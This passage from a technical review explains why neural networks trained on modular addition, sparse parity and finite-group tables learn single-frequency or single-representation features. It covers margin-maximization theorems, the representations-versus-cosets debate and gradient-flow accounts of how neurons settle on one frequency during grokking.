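Each term involves only one frequency. Because the weights are real numbers, the terms for j and p − j combine into twice the product of the three strengths, multiplied by the cosine of (phase of u + phase of v − phase of w). Changing a phase doesn't change the norm, so this cosine equals 1 for the best neuron, which gives the theorem's rule for the output phase.

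### Why one frequency is best

Let a_j, b_j and c_j be the strengths of u, v and w at frequency j. The remaining problem is to choose these strengths to make the sum of a_j·b_j·c_j over all frequencies as large as possible, while keeping the sum of all their squares fixed, say at 1.

If a neuron uses one frequency, the product of its three strengths is largest when each is 1/√3, or about 0.577, which gives 0.192. If it divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each of the six strengths is about 0.408, each product is 0.068, and the sum is 0.136. With n equal frequencies the sum is 0.192/√n, which is only 0.033 for a neuron spread over all 35 frequencies at p = 71. Uneven mixtures also give a smaller sum than a single frequency does. For example, a neuron with 90 percent of its squared norm at one frequency and 10 percent at another has a sum of 0.170.

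To see that no mix of frequencies does better than a single one, let z_j be the share of the squared norm at frequency j. The product at that frequency is at most 0.192·z_j^1.5. Since z_j is between 0 and 1, z_j^1.5 is smaller than z_j unless z_j is 0 or 1. The shares add up to 1, so the sum of the products is below 0.192 unless one frequency has all of the squared norm.

The objective favors a single frequency because it multiplies three strengths. The squaring neuron supplies two input factors, and the output weights supply the third. If the objective multiplied only two strengths, the best sum would be 0.5 no matter how many frequencies shared the weights.

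### Why the network needs every frequency

Each neuron should use one frequency, but the network must still give every pair the same gap. Morwani and colleagues build such a network from the clock's score, which expands into four products, each with one factor that depends on a, one on b and one on c. Two squaring neurons can compute each product, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. The network therefore uses eight neurons per frequency, or 4(p − 1) for all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. When every frequency has equal weight, the cosines sum to (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. All pairs then have the same gap and all wrong answers tie, which completes the certificate.

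The certificate also implies that every other network with the largest margin must have the same gap on every pair and a tie among the wrong answers, because otherwise its average would exceed the upper limit. For a given pair, the scores are therefore flat except for a spike at the right answer. The Fourier transform of a spike has equal strength at every frequency, and a neuron with frequency k contributes only that frequency, so the wrong answers can all tie only if the network has neurons at every frequency. In the p = 7 example, they tied only when the network included k = 3 along with the other two frequencies.

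The same reasoning gives the more exact prediction that the sum of the cubed sizes of the neurons at each frequency must be the same for all frequencies.

### How much margin a lookup table loses

The memorizing network that Morwani and colleagues construct uses two neurons for each pair (a, b) in the table. Both neurons have an input weight of 1 for the value of a, but for the value of b, the first has a weight of 1 and the second has −1. Their output weights to the right answer are 1/4 and −1/4, respectively. For their own pair, the two neurons together contribute 4/4 − 0 = 1. For a pair that shares only one of the two numbers, they contribute 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The construction works for any table of answers, including a random one.

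Like the ReLU lookup neuron, these neurons are equally strong at every frequency, so they fall as far short of the best neuron as the calculation above allows for equal frequencies. The best rescaling makes each neuron's three nonzero weights the same size, but even then the normalized margin is only 0.385/p². For p = 71 this is 0.000076, about a sixth of the maximum. Nearly all of the loss comes from spreading each neuron over 35 frequencies, which reduces the margin by a factor of √35 ≈ 5.9.

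This network is a poor example of a solution that training could have found but didn't, because at p = 71 it needs 10,082 neurons, and Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500. A more compact lookup table fits. For each value k of the first input, a pair of neurons can multiply an indicator, which is 1 if a = k and 0 otherwise, by the stored answer (k + b) mod p. Summing these products over k gives the remainder r. The output weights, with one extra neuron that supplies a constant, then turn r into the score 2cr − c² for each possible answer c. This table gets every pair right with 143 neurons, so a network of 500 squaring neurons could have solved the task without single-frequency neurons. Its normalized margin, however, is thousands of times smaller than the maximum.

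### What trained networks do

Morwani and colleagues trained their networks for 40,000 steps of gradient descent on the complete table for p = 71, with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001. They doubled the step size ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient becomes tiny late in training.

With squaring neurons and the L2,3 penalty, the normalized margin rose towards the predicted maximum. At the start of training, each neuron's input weights mixed many frequencies. By the end, almost all of their power (squared strength) was at one frequency. Every frequency was present, each in roughly the same number of neurons. Edelman and colleagues show the same results for p = 23, including a margin curve that levels off at the predicted value.

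They also trained a ReLU network with the ordinary L2 penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover. Most of its neurons had about 90 percent of their power at one frequency, though no calculation predicts that figure. All the frequencies again appeared in similar numbers. The weights looked like waves with kinks, which Edelman and colleagues suspect come from the kink in ReLU.

The theory fits the squaring network unusually well. It predicted a number and a shape with no adjustable parameters, and the network matched both. The test is still limited, because the network and penalty were chosen to suit the proof.

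### Does training reach the largest margin?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training ends close to the lowest penalized loss. Wei and colleagues prove this for a noisy version of gradient descent, but only for infinitely wide networks whose neurons have ν = 2. The squaring neurons have ν = 3, and real networks are finite.

Lyu and Li's theorem can't fill this gap, because a stationary point may be far from the best solution. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two ReLU neurons and two training examples of the same class, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4). Suppose one neuron starts active on both examples and the other on neither. The inactive neuron receives no gradient, so it never changes, and the active neuron learns both examples by itself. To give both examples a margin of 1 this way, the squared weights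 must add up to at least 8. With one neuron for each example, a total of about 3.9 would be enough, and for other pairs of examples the difference can be as large as we like.

This unlucky start has a positive probability under standard random initialization, though it is below 1 percent for these two examples. Vardi and colleagues also show that fully connected networks without nonlinearities always reach the largest margin. They show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer reaches at least a local optimum if every neuron receives a nonzero input on every example at the end of training.

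Inferior stationary points also exist for squaring neurons, which have no inactive side and which Vardi and colleagues didn't study. If all of a squaring neuron's weights are zero, small changes to them have no first-order effect on the scores. Adding 492 such neurons to the best network with eight neurons, which is enough for a clock with one frequency, therefore still gives a stationary point. At p = 71 this network can't contain all 35 frequencies, so by the theorem of Morwani and colleagues its margin isn't the largest.

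The best reply to this objection is that the measured margin came close to the maximum in the published runs for p = 23 and p = 71, so gradient descent didn't get stuck at an inferior point. That justifies using the theorem to explain those networks, but it doesn't show why they avoided the inferior points, or whether networks of other sizes would. Answering those questions requires following the weights during training. Gradient-flow studies such as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) attempt this for a simplified problem motivated by the same network.

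### The unusual norm and the squaring neurons

Almost nobody trains networks with an L2,3 penalty. The theorem of Wei and colleagues holds for any norm, so its claim about vanishing penalties still applies under other penalties, but the network with the largest margin may be different. Edelman and colleagues defend L2,3 as the natural norm for squaring neurons, just as L2 is for ReLU neurons. In both cases the exponent matches ν, so the network can divide its weight among neurons without increasing the penalty.

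The norm matters most for the prediction that every frequency appears. With squaring neurons and the L2 norm, each additional frequency reduces the scores because it divides the weight among more neurons. For example, p = 29 has 14 frequencies, and each can be built with the eight-neuron construction. With the L2,3 norm, a network with all 14 has a larger margin than one with only the seven frequencies 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 13, as the theorem requires. With the L2 norm, the seven-frequency network has a margin about 15 percent larger. The proof that all frequencies appear therefore doesn't apply to ordinary weight decay on squaring neurons.

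This may help explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained with ordinary weight decay relied on only five of the 56 frequencies. But a transformer differs from the squaring network in many ways, so the norm is only one possible reason.

The lookup tables show that squaring neurons do not force a network to use sinusoids. But squaring does supply the product of three factors that makes a single frequency best, and the same calculation is not as simple for ReLU. The ReLU experiment suggests that something similar happens there, but the margin theory applies to that case only by analogy. Morwani and colleagues find further support in parity and other groups, where the same method also predicts the learned features.

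### Training on part of the table

The certificate requires a schedule that tests every pair equally, so the theorem covers only networks trained on the complete table. The grokking experiments left out a large part of the table. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed this case for the same squaring network in *Why Do You Grok?*

They begin with lazy training, also called the kernel regime, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a weighted sum of fixed features determined by its random start. They prove that such a network can't do well on unseen pairs unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of the table, however large p is. Before training, nothing distinguishes one input symbol from another. Because of this symmetry, the fixed features suit the real addition table no better than the same table with its symbols shuffled, and there are far too many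 shuffled tables for one limited set of features to suit them all. But these features can fit the training pairs perfectly if the network is moderately wide, which would explain why networks memorize first.

A network that leaves the kernel regime can generalize from less data. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network generalizes from roughly p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, if its margin is large enough relative to its largest weight. This share shrinks as p grows, halving each time p becomes eight times larger. They measure the margin relative to the largest weight because earlier research indicates that the Adam optimizer, which most grokking experiments use, implicitly limits that weight.

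Their experiments fit this account. The features implied by the network's gradients barely changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, and then changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights shortened the delay before generalization, and could eliminate it.

This result supports the idea that large margins matter when part of the table is missing. But it is about accuracy and doesn't show whether the weights are sinusoids. It also uses a different norm from Morwani and colleagues, so we can't directly combine the two theorems. Mohamadi and colleagues add that, in their experience, gradient descent didn't seem to find the solution Andrey Gromov wrote down for this network, although Gromov claimed that training finds it. That needn't contradict the theorem for the complete table, because that theorem allows many combinations of phases.

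With few enough training pairs, maximizing the margin can favour memorization. A lookup table needs neurons only for the pairs in the training set, so its normalized margin is 0.385 divided by the number of those pairs. The clock network that is best for the complete table has the same margin on any part of it. At p = 71, the lookup table has the larger margin below about 830 pairs, or 17 percent of the complete table. At p = 113, the threshold is about 13 percent, well below the 30 percent that Nanda and colleagues used. These percentages are only rough estimates of where maximizing the margin favours memorization, because a clock network adapted to the training pairs could have a larger margin than the one for the complete table.

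## Parities and finite groups: the margin argument on harder tasks

If margin maximization explains why networks use sinusoids for modular addition, it should also predict what they learn on tasks with a different structure. Morwani and colleagues applied the certificate-pair method from their modular addition proof to two such tasks, sparse parity and composition in finite groups.

### Sparse parity

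In sparse parity, the input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k particular numbers on the list. The network has to learn from examples which k matter. With n = 10 and k = 4, there are 210 possible sets, and knowing the values of any three of the four relevant inputs gives no information about the answer.

The network has one hidden layer, neurons that raise their totals to the power k, and two outputs, one for each answer. Multiplying all its weights by t multiplies its scores by t^(k+1), so Morwani and colleagues measure the weights with the L2,k+1 norm, which plays the same role here as L2,3 did for squaring neurons. They prove that with at least 2^(k−1) neurons the largest normalized margin is

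k! · √(2 / (k + 1)^(k+1))

For k = 4 this margin is 24·√(2/3125), or about 0.607. In any network that reaches it, the active neurons have nonzero weights only on the k relevant inputs, and within each neuron those weights are all the same size. Each neuron's two output weights are equal and opposite, and their combined L2 norm equals the size of one input weight. The output weight to the answer 1 is positive if an even number of the neuron's input weights are negative, and negative if an odd number are.

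The reason is easier to see than for modular addition. To get a neuron's average gap, we expand the k-th power, multiply by the right answer and average over all inputs. Every term averages to zero except the one that contains each relevant input exactly once. The average gap is therefore √2·k! times the product of the k relevant weights and the size of the output weights. Weights on irrelevant inputs use up norm without adding to this product. As in the modular addition proof, the product is largest when its factors are all equal.

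Other correct solutions exist. For k = 2, the neurons (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² differ by 4x₁x₂, which is all the network needs. But this combination of four neurons is also right on every input:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)² + (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)² − (x₁ − x₂ − x₃)² = 8x₁x₂

Every neuron in the network depends on the irrelevant input x₃, but the effects of x₃ cancel when the neurons' outputs are summed. Even after the best rescaling of input and output weights, the network's normalized margin is a third below the maximum. So unlike accuracy alone, margin maximization favors networks that ignore x₃.

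Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 40 neurons on the case n = 10, k = 4 for 30,000 steps, with an L2,5 penalty. Its margin approached the predicted value, and its largest neurons had the predicted weights. This is a success, although the activation function raises its input to the power k, which builds the number of relevant inputs into the network.

Morwani and colleagues describe a parallel result for logical formulas by Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), who studied ReLU networks trained on read-once DNFs. These are formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D and E)" in which no variable appears twice. With the output weights held fixed, every network with the largest margin has neurons that line up with the individual clauses. Bronstein and colleagues prove this quite differently, by showing how to slightly alter any network without this property to give it a larger margin.

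### Adding more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the modular addition theorem to sums of k numbers, (a₁ + … + aₖ) mod p. Their neurons also raise their totals to the power k. In a network with the largest margin, each neuron again uses a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its k input phases, and every frequency appears. The margin is

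2·k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2))

which for k = 2 reduces to the formula of Morwani and colleagues.

The theorem requires at least 2^(2k−2)·(p − 1) neurons. We can recover this number from the parity result. The clock's score cos(w(a₁ + … + aₖ − c)) expands into 2^k products, each with one factor for every input and one for the candidate answer. Multiplying the k input factors is the same problem as computing a parity of k inputs, for which 2^(k−1) neurons are enough. The 2^k products therefore use 2^(2k−1) neurons per frequency, and there are (p − 1)/2 frequencies. At p = 47, this comes to 184 neurons for two inputs, 736 for three and 2,944 for four. The complete table grows far faster, from 2,209 entries for two inputs to almost 4.9 million for four. Li and colleagues note that a smaller width might be enough.

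A network of 2,944 neurons trained on half of the four-input table for p = 47 learned weights that were cosines, with a single frequency for each neuron. A one-layer transformer matched this pattern less closely. Each dimension of the product of its key and query matrices, which determine the attention weights, contained two superimposed cosines with different frequencies. Grokking also became weaker as the number of inputs rose.

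### Groups and their representations

Modular addition belongs to a much larger family of tasks. A group is a set of operations that can be carried out one after another, where doing nothing counts as an operation and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, and so do the six rearrangements of three objects, called S3. One leaves everything in place, three swap two objects, and two are cycles that move every object along by one place, one in each direction. Carrying out any two in succession has the same effect as one of the six, so a network can learn the table of 36 results just as it learns the addition table.

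Unlike in addition, order matters when combining permutations. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

A representation gives each group element g a square matrix R(g) so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, R(a)R(b) = R(ab). Its dimension is the number of rows in each matrix. S3 has a trivial representation, which gives every element the number 1, and a sign representation, which gives 1 to the identity and the cycles and −1 to the swaps. It also has a standard representation of dimension 2. If we put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement becomes a rotation or reflection of the plane, which a 2×2 matrix describes. These three representations are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller blocks, and every other representation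 of S3 is a combination of them.

The character of an element is the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix. Two rearrangements belong to the same class if relabelling the objects turns one into the other, and all elements of a class have the same character.

| Representation | Identity | Three swaps | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 0 | −1 |

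Characters are useful because they are largest at the identity. Suppose a network scores each candidate answer c by the character of ab·c⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, ab·c⁻¹ is the identity, so no other candidate can score higher. With the standard representation of S3, the right answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1. With the sign representation alone, the right answer ties with two wrong ones.

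The clock is a special case. Turning a hand through the angle 2πka/p is a representation of modular addition by 2×2 rotation matrices, and the character of this representation is twice the clock's score. A Fourier feature is an entry in one of these matrices.

### The theorem for groups

The natural guess is that every neuron should use a single irreducible representation, as it used a single frequency before. Morwani and colleagues prove this for squaring networks trained on the complete table of a group whose irreducible representations all consist of real numbers. Leaving out the trivial representation and writing d for the dimension of each of the others, they need at least 2·Σd³ neurons. The largest normalized margin is

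2 / (3·√(3|G|) · Σd^2.5)

where |G| is the number of elements. Every neuron in a network that reaches it uses one non-trivial representation, and every non-trivial representation appears in at least one neuron.

For S3 the dimensions are 1 and 2. The theorem therefore needs 2·(1 + 8) = 18 neurons, and the margin is about 0.0236.

For S3, the argument also requires weighting the wrong scores. The proof for modular addition replaced the highest wrong score with a plain average of all the wrong scores. In S3, a plain average favours sign neurons, whose average gap is about 40 percent larger than that of standard neurons. A network made only of sign neurons can't separate the right answer from the two wrong ones that differ from it by a cycle, so the certificate fails. Those two answers each get a weight of 0.275, and the three that differ by a swap each get 0.150. With these weights, sign and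 standard neurons have equal average gaps, and the best network can contain both.

These weights must be positive, and the extra condition guarantees that they are. It requires that, for each class other than the identity, the sum of d^1.5 times the character over the non-trivial representations is negative. For S3, this sum is 1·(−1) + 2.83·0 = −1 for the swaps and 1·1 + 2.83·(−1) = −1.83 for the cycles, so the theorem applies.

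Morwani and colleagues tested the theorem on rearrangements of three, four and five objects, using 30, 200 and 2,000 squaring neurons. The theorem requires 18, 126 and 1,190, respectively. The margin approached the predicted value each time. The neurons began as mixtures of representations and each ended up in a single one, with more neurons in the higher-dimensional representations.

The condition holds only narrowly for S5, where the total for permutations that move all five objects in one cycle is −0.30. It fails for S6, because the total for permutations that cycle four objects and swap the other two is about +10.

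When it fails, Morwani and colleagues offer a weaker result. We pick some of the representations and an equal number of classes, solve two sets of linear equations for the weights, and check that no weight is negative and that nothing we left out would do better. A choice that passes describes a network with the largest margin. Each neuron in that network still uses one representation, but the representations we left out don't appear, and some wrong answers score lower than others. Morwani and colleagues don't prove that every group has a choice that passes.

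### Representations or cosets?

The group theorem was meant to explain an earlier finding by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023). In *A Toy Model of Universality*, they trained ordinary ReLU networks on group tables and concluded that the networks multiply representation matrices. In their account, the first weights store R(a) and R(b), the hidden layer computes the product R(ab), and the output weights turn it into characters.

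The main example was a network with 128 hidden neurons trained on S5, which has 120 elements. Of these neurons, 119 used the four-dimensional standard representation, seven used the sign representation, and two never became active. The characters of those two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting the standard representation's product R(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The same analysis worked, to varying degrees, on seven groups and on transformers.

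The choice of representations was much less regular. Chughtai and colleagues found that, over 50 random starts on S5, networks most often learned just two representations, usually the sign and the standard one. Some learned more, and some learned a five-dimensional representation, but none learned the six-dimensional one. The researchers call this weak universality because every network uses circuits from the same family, but which ones it uses varies from run to run.

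Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s. They describe the neurons in terms of cosets, the equal-sized batches into which a smaller group divides the elements of a larger group that contains it. For example, sorting the 120 elements of S5 by where they send the first object gives five cosets of 24.

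A neuron can use these batches to test whether a combined rearrangement sends object i to place j. This happens exactly when the first step moves i to the place from which the second step moves an object to j. The neuron assigns each of the five places a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the number for the place after the first step and subtracts the number for the place before the second, so the total is zero only if the places match. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a partner neuron with the opposite signs is needed to detect the other mismatches. If either neuron is active, that is evidence against every answer that sends i to j. The 25 combinations of i and j are enough to identify any rearrangement.

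By Stander and colleagues' measure, over 99 percent of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most were almost perfectly concentrated. Removing the neurons that showed none left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect every mismatch. The average loss fell from about 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻¹³, even though the networks had never trained with this function. They argue that there would be no reason to expect this drop if the networks were using matrix multiplication.

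We can't tell from the scores which account is right, because both can predict the same scores. The standard character of a rearrangement is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. Scoring c by the standard character of ab·c⁻¹ therefore means counting the objects that ab and c send to the same place, then subtracting one. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link between shared cosets and characters.

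Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the neurons correctly but incompletely. The missing piece is a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices merely shuffle. In S3 these are the three corners of the triangle. In networks trained on S4, the weights contained the corners of a tetrahedron, and for S5 the standard representation shuffles five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron uses two of these corners, q and r, and another vector s that is the same across the circuit. Its weights are

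u(a) = q·R(a)s, v(b) = −s·R(b)r, w(c) = −q·R(c)r

where the dot multiplies two vectors to give a number. Since every weight is a combination of entries of R, the neuron uses a single representation. And since R only moves corners to corners, the input weights take no more values than there are corners, which produces the cosets. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of corners.

This also answers a question that Chughtai and colleagues left open. S5 has two representations of dimension 4, the standard one and its product with the sign, yet networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation has a set of five corners, so a circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for the other has ten, so a circuit needs 100, which is most of a 128-neuron network. More generally, the order in which networks favoured the representations matches the size of the smallest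 set, not the dimension. The explanation fits well, but Wu and colleagues proposed it when the frequencies were already known.

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove that networks are accurate. A program builds an idealized network from the explanation, calculates its margin, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized network's. If the bound is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right. Across 100 networks trained on S5, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any of them. That doesn't refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues concede that their bounds may have been looser than necessary. They also repeated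 Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe, and got results in the same direction, so those interventions support the coset account less than they first appear to.

### What the dispute means for the margin theorem

The theorem's claim about single neurons comes out of the dispute well. All 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks had neurons restricted to single representations, and the other two teams reported the same pattern. The proof even implies something more specific than the theorem states. Working through the cases in which its inequalities become equalities, a neuron has the largest average gap only if its weights have the form

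u(a) = x·R(a)y, v(b) = y·R(b)z, w(c) = x·R(c)z

for some vectors x, y and z, apart from scaling. This is the form that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks, since their two minus signs cancel when we multiply the three weights. But the theorem lets x and z point in any direction, while the trained networks chose them from a finite set of corners. So the margin argument for squaring neurons doesn't explain the cosets. ReLU may be responsible, but nobody in this dispute derives the corners from a selection principle.

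The claim that every representation appears fits the experiments much less well. The networks of Chughtai and colleagues usually contained two of the six non-trivial representations of S5, and never the six-dimensional one, to which the theorem's construction gives the most neurons. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes squaring neurons, the L2,3 norm and the complete table. It also needs 1,190 neurons, and these networks had 128. Still, anyone using the theorem to predict which representations an ordinary network contains would have been wrong.

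Margin maximization has a harder time explaining why networks prefer the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues report that the product of the standard and sign representations performs better for the same weight norm, so training should have favoured the product if it simply found the best network for its norm. The number of neurons each circuit needs predicts the preference better.

Some of the networks that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain support the same conclusion. In these networks, the vector s varied from neuron to neuron instead of staying the same. They had a higher loss and larger weights than the networks that fit the explanation, so a solution better on both counts was available, and training had apparently settled in a local minimum before reaching it.

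## Training dynamics: how neurons settle on one frequency and in what order features appear

The margin theorem describes the weights a network would have if training reached the largest margin. It does not determine which frequency each neuron settles on, when it does so, or whether training reaches those weights. Several teams have tried to answer these questions by tracking the weights from their random initialization.

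They mostly study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then change continuously, and differential equations describe their path.

### Small starting weights and stepwise learning

How much a network's features change during training depends heavily on the size of its starting weights. For example, the toy network learns to multiply its input by 4 using two weights, w₁ and w₂. If w₁ starts at 100 and w₂ at 0, gradient flow only has to raise w₂ to about 0.04, and w₁ changes by less than 0.00001. The hidden neuron computes almost exactly 100x throughout, which is called lazy training. If both weights start at 0.01, both end at 2, and the hidden neuron goes from computing 0.01x to computing 2x, which is called rich training. Lazy training can't create a Fourier feature that wasn't there at the start, so theories of how features form usually assume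 small starting weights.

Small weights put the network close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. If w₁ and w₂ are both zero, changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so both gradients are zero, but raising both together lowers the loss. Near this point, the weights barely change at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight.

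Now let the target multiplier be s, and let the two weights start equal. If the loss is half the squared error and the squares of the inputs average 1, the product m = w₁w₂ follows

dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

The value of m grows slowly while it is tiny, speeds up, and slows down again as it approaches s. Starting from m = 0.0001, it gets halfway to s at about t = 1.3 when s = 4, and at about t = 4.6 when s = 1. So a linear network that has to multiply one input by 4 and another by 1 lowers its loss in two steps, from 8.5 to 0.5 and then to 0, with a plateau in between. If m starts at 0.00000001 instead, the steps come at about t = 2.5 and t = 9.2. They are just as steep, but the plateaus are longer.

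Singular value decomposition splits any linear map into independent channels like these two, each carrying one direction of the input to one direction of the output with a certain strength. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. When the starting weights already line up with the channels, the network learns the channels one after another, strongest first. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, note that later research found the same behaviour when training starts from tiny random weights, and that extra layers strengthen it. Simon and colleagues compare solvable cases like this one to the harmonic oscillator in physics.

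Linear networks can't do modular addition, but the same pattern of slow and fast growth appears in networks that can.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

He and colleagues follow the neurons of a squaring network trained on the complete addition table. Their network uses the same input weights for both numbers, whereas the margin theorem's network has a separate set for each. Random weights contain every frequency, so at each frequency a neuron has an input wave with strength α and phase φ, and an output wave with strength β and phase ψ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase, as the margin theorem's phase rule requires when both inputs have the same phase.

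While all the weights are tiny, the scores are close to zero and softmax gives every answer about the same probability. Neurons then have almost no effect on one another's gradients, and neither do the different frequencies within a neuron. At every frequency,

dα/dt = 2pαβ · cos D

dβ/dt = pα² · cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) · sin D

(He and colleagues print a minus sign before α²/β, but their separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus.)

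Under the first two equations, both waves grow when the misalignment is less than 90 degrees and shrink when it is more. Under the third, the phases turn towards alignment, and they turn faster when the waves are stronger. The phases don't turn when the misalignment is exactly 180 degrees, but the slightest deviation turns them towards alignment.

All the frequencies therefore grow or shrink at once, and small differences between them become large ones. Suppose two frequencies are already aligned and α is √2 times β, the ratio that growing waves approach. The equations then reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². After a change of units, this is

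da/dt = a², with the solution a(t) = a₀ / (1 − a₀t)

| Time | Frequency starting at 0.10 | Frequency starting at 0.12 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 6.0 |

The lead has grown from 20 percent to sixfold. The solution goes to infinity soon afterwards, but the equations stop applying before then because the scores are no longer small.

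If each strength grew in proportion to itself, as in da/dt = a, the ratio would stay at 1.2 and the neuron would keep its mixture of frequencies. The square appears because a squaring neuron's contribution is a product of three strengths, two from the inputs and one from the output. In the margin calculation, the same three factors made a single frequency better than any mixture.

He and colleagues call this the lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency's random starting strengths and misalignment act as its ticket. They prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. The time this takes is proportional to log p and inversely proportional to p times the starting strength. The proof doesn't cover frequencies with different starting strengths, but the equations show how strength and misalignment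 trade off. When α and β start equal, a frequency that is 90 degrees out of alignment takes about 21 percent longer to reach the explosive stage than a perfectly aligned one, but it can still win if it starts more than 21 percent stronger. In simulations that varied both factors, frequencies that started stronger and less misaligned were stronger after 10,000 steps.

A neuron's phases satisfy the phase rule early, while its weights are still far too small to affect the network's answers. While the equations hold, the product α²β·sin D stays constant, so the misalignment D has to shrink as the waves grow. If α and β start equal and D starts at 60 degrees, D falls to about 3.5 degrees by the time β has doubled.

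The theorems on phases assume that each neuron starts with only one frequency, and they cover only early training, while the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The squaring network is awkward to train in practice because the growth law that separates frequencies within a neuron also separates neurons from one another, so a few well-aligned neurons become huge and the rest hardly grow. He and colleagues suggest rescaling the gradients to prevent this.

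ReLU networks train much more reliably, but the theory for them is less complete. He et al. calculate that a ReLU neuron already at one frequency mostly stays there, with some leakage to multiples of that frequency. At r times the main frequency, the gradient is smaller by a factor of order r². In their experiments, a neuron that started at frequency 1 acquired small input weights at frequencies 3 and 5 and small output weights at 2 and 3. This leakage accounts for the kinks that Morwani et al. saw in their ReLU network's waves. The calculation doesn't show how a ReLU neuron that starts with a mixture of frequencies settles on one.

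### How neurons cancel one another's errors

A neuron with a single frequency can't add correctly by itself. Writing w for 2πk/p, an aligned neuron contributes to the score of answer c an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the clock's score. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase φ. If the neurons at this frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, the errors cancel while the clock terms reinforce one another. He et al. found nearly evenly spread phases in a trained ReLU network with 512 neurons and p = 23.

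The factor in front is harder to remove, because it contains no phase. At some frequencies, it leaves the network with almost no signal for some pairs. Summed over all the frequencies, it produces two false peaks, at 2a mod p and 2b mod p. For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer is 2 and the false peaks are at 3 and 1. Up to a common factor, the scores are 1.25 for the right answer, 0.375 for each false peak, and −0.5 for the rest. Making all the weights larger widens these gaps until softmax gives nearly all the probability to the right answer.

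The false peaks come from using the same input weights for both numbers. A network with separate weights can also cancel them, and any network with the largest margin must cancel them, because it gives every wrong answer the same score.

To measure how much the spread of frequencies and phases matters, He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 equally strong neurons. With evenly spread phases, the loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.60 for two, 0.03 for four, and less than 10⁻¹⁴ for all eleven. With all eleven frequencies but phases covering only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than guessing. Variety is therefore efficient for a fixed number of equally strong neurons, but these hand-built networks don't explain why training produces it. The random start explains that, because every frequency and phase is equally likely to win in a given neuron, so a wide network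 ends up with all of them.

According to He and colleagues, earlier theorists treated the neurons as a continuous population. Yuandong Tian (2024) derived heuristically how the frequencies of such a population change, and Wang and Wang (2025) formalized the idea under a symmetry constraint. The lottery calculation, by contrast, works for individual neurons in a finite network.

### Three stages of grokking

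He and colleagues also trained their ReLU network on 75 percent of the pairs for p = 23, with a strong weight decay of 2.0. They divided the run into three stages by whether the loss gradient or weight decay has more influence.

During the first stage, the loss gradient dominates and the weights grow quickly. The network reaches 100 percent accuracy on its training pairs and about 70 percent on the held-out pairs. The 70 percent is misleading because it comes entirely from pairs whose mirror image is in the training set, which make up about 72 percent of the held-out pairs. The input weights are shared, so a network that has learned 3 + 8 also gets 8 + 3 right. It fails completely on the remaining held-out pairs.

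After about 1,000 steps, the network has memorized the training pairs that appear in both orders, (a, b) and (b, a), but its accuracy on pairs that appear in only one order has dropped to zero. It learns those later. By step 2,200, each neuron has one leading frequency, with noise at the others.

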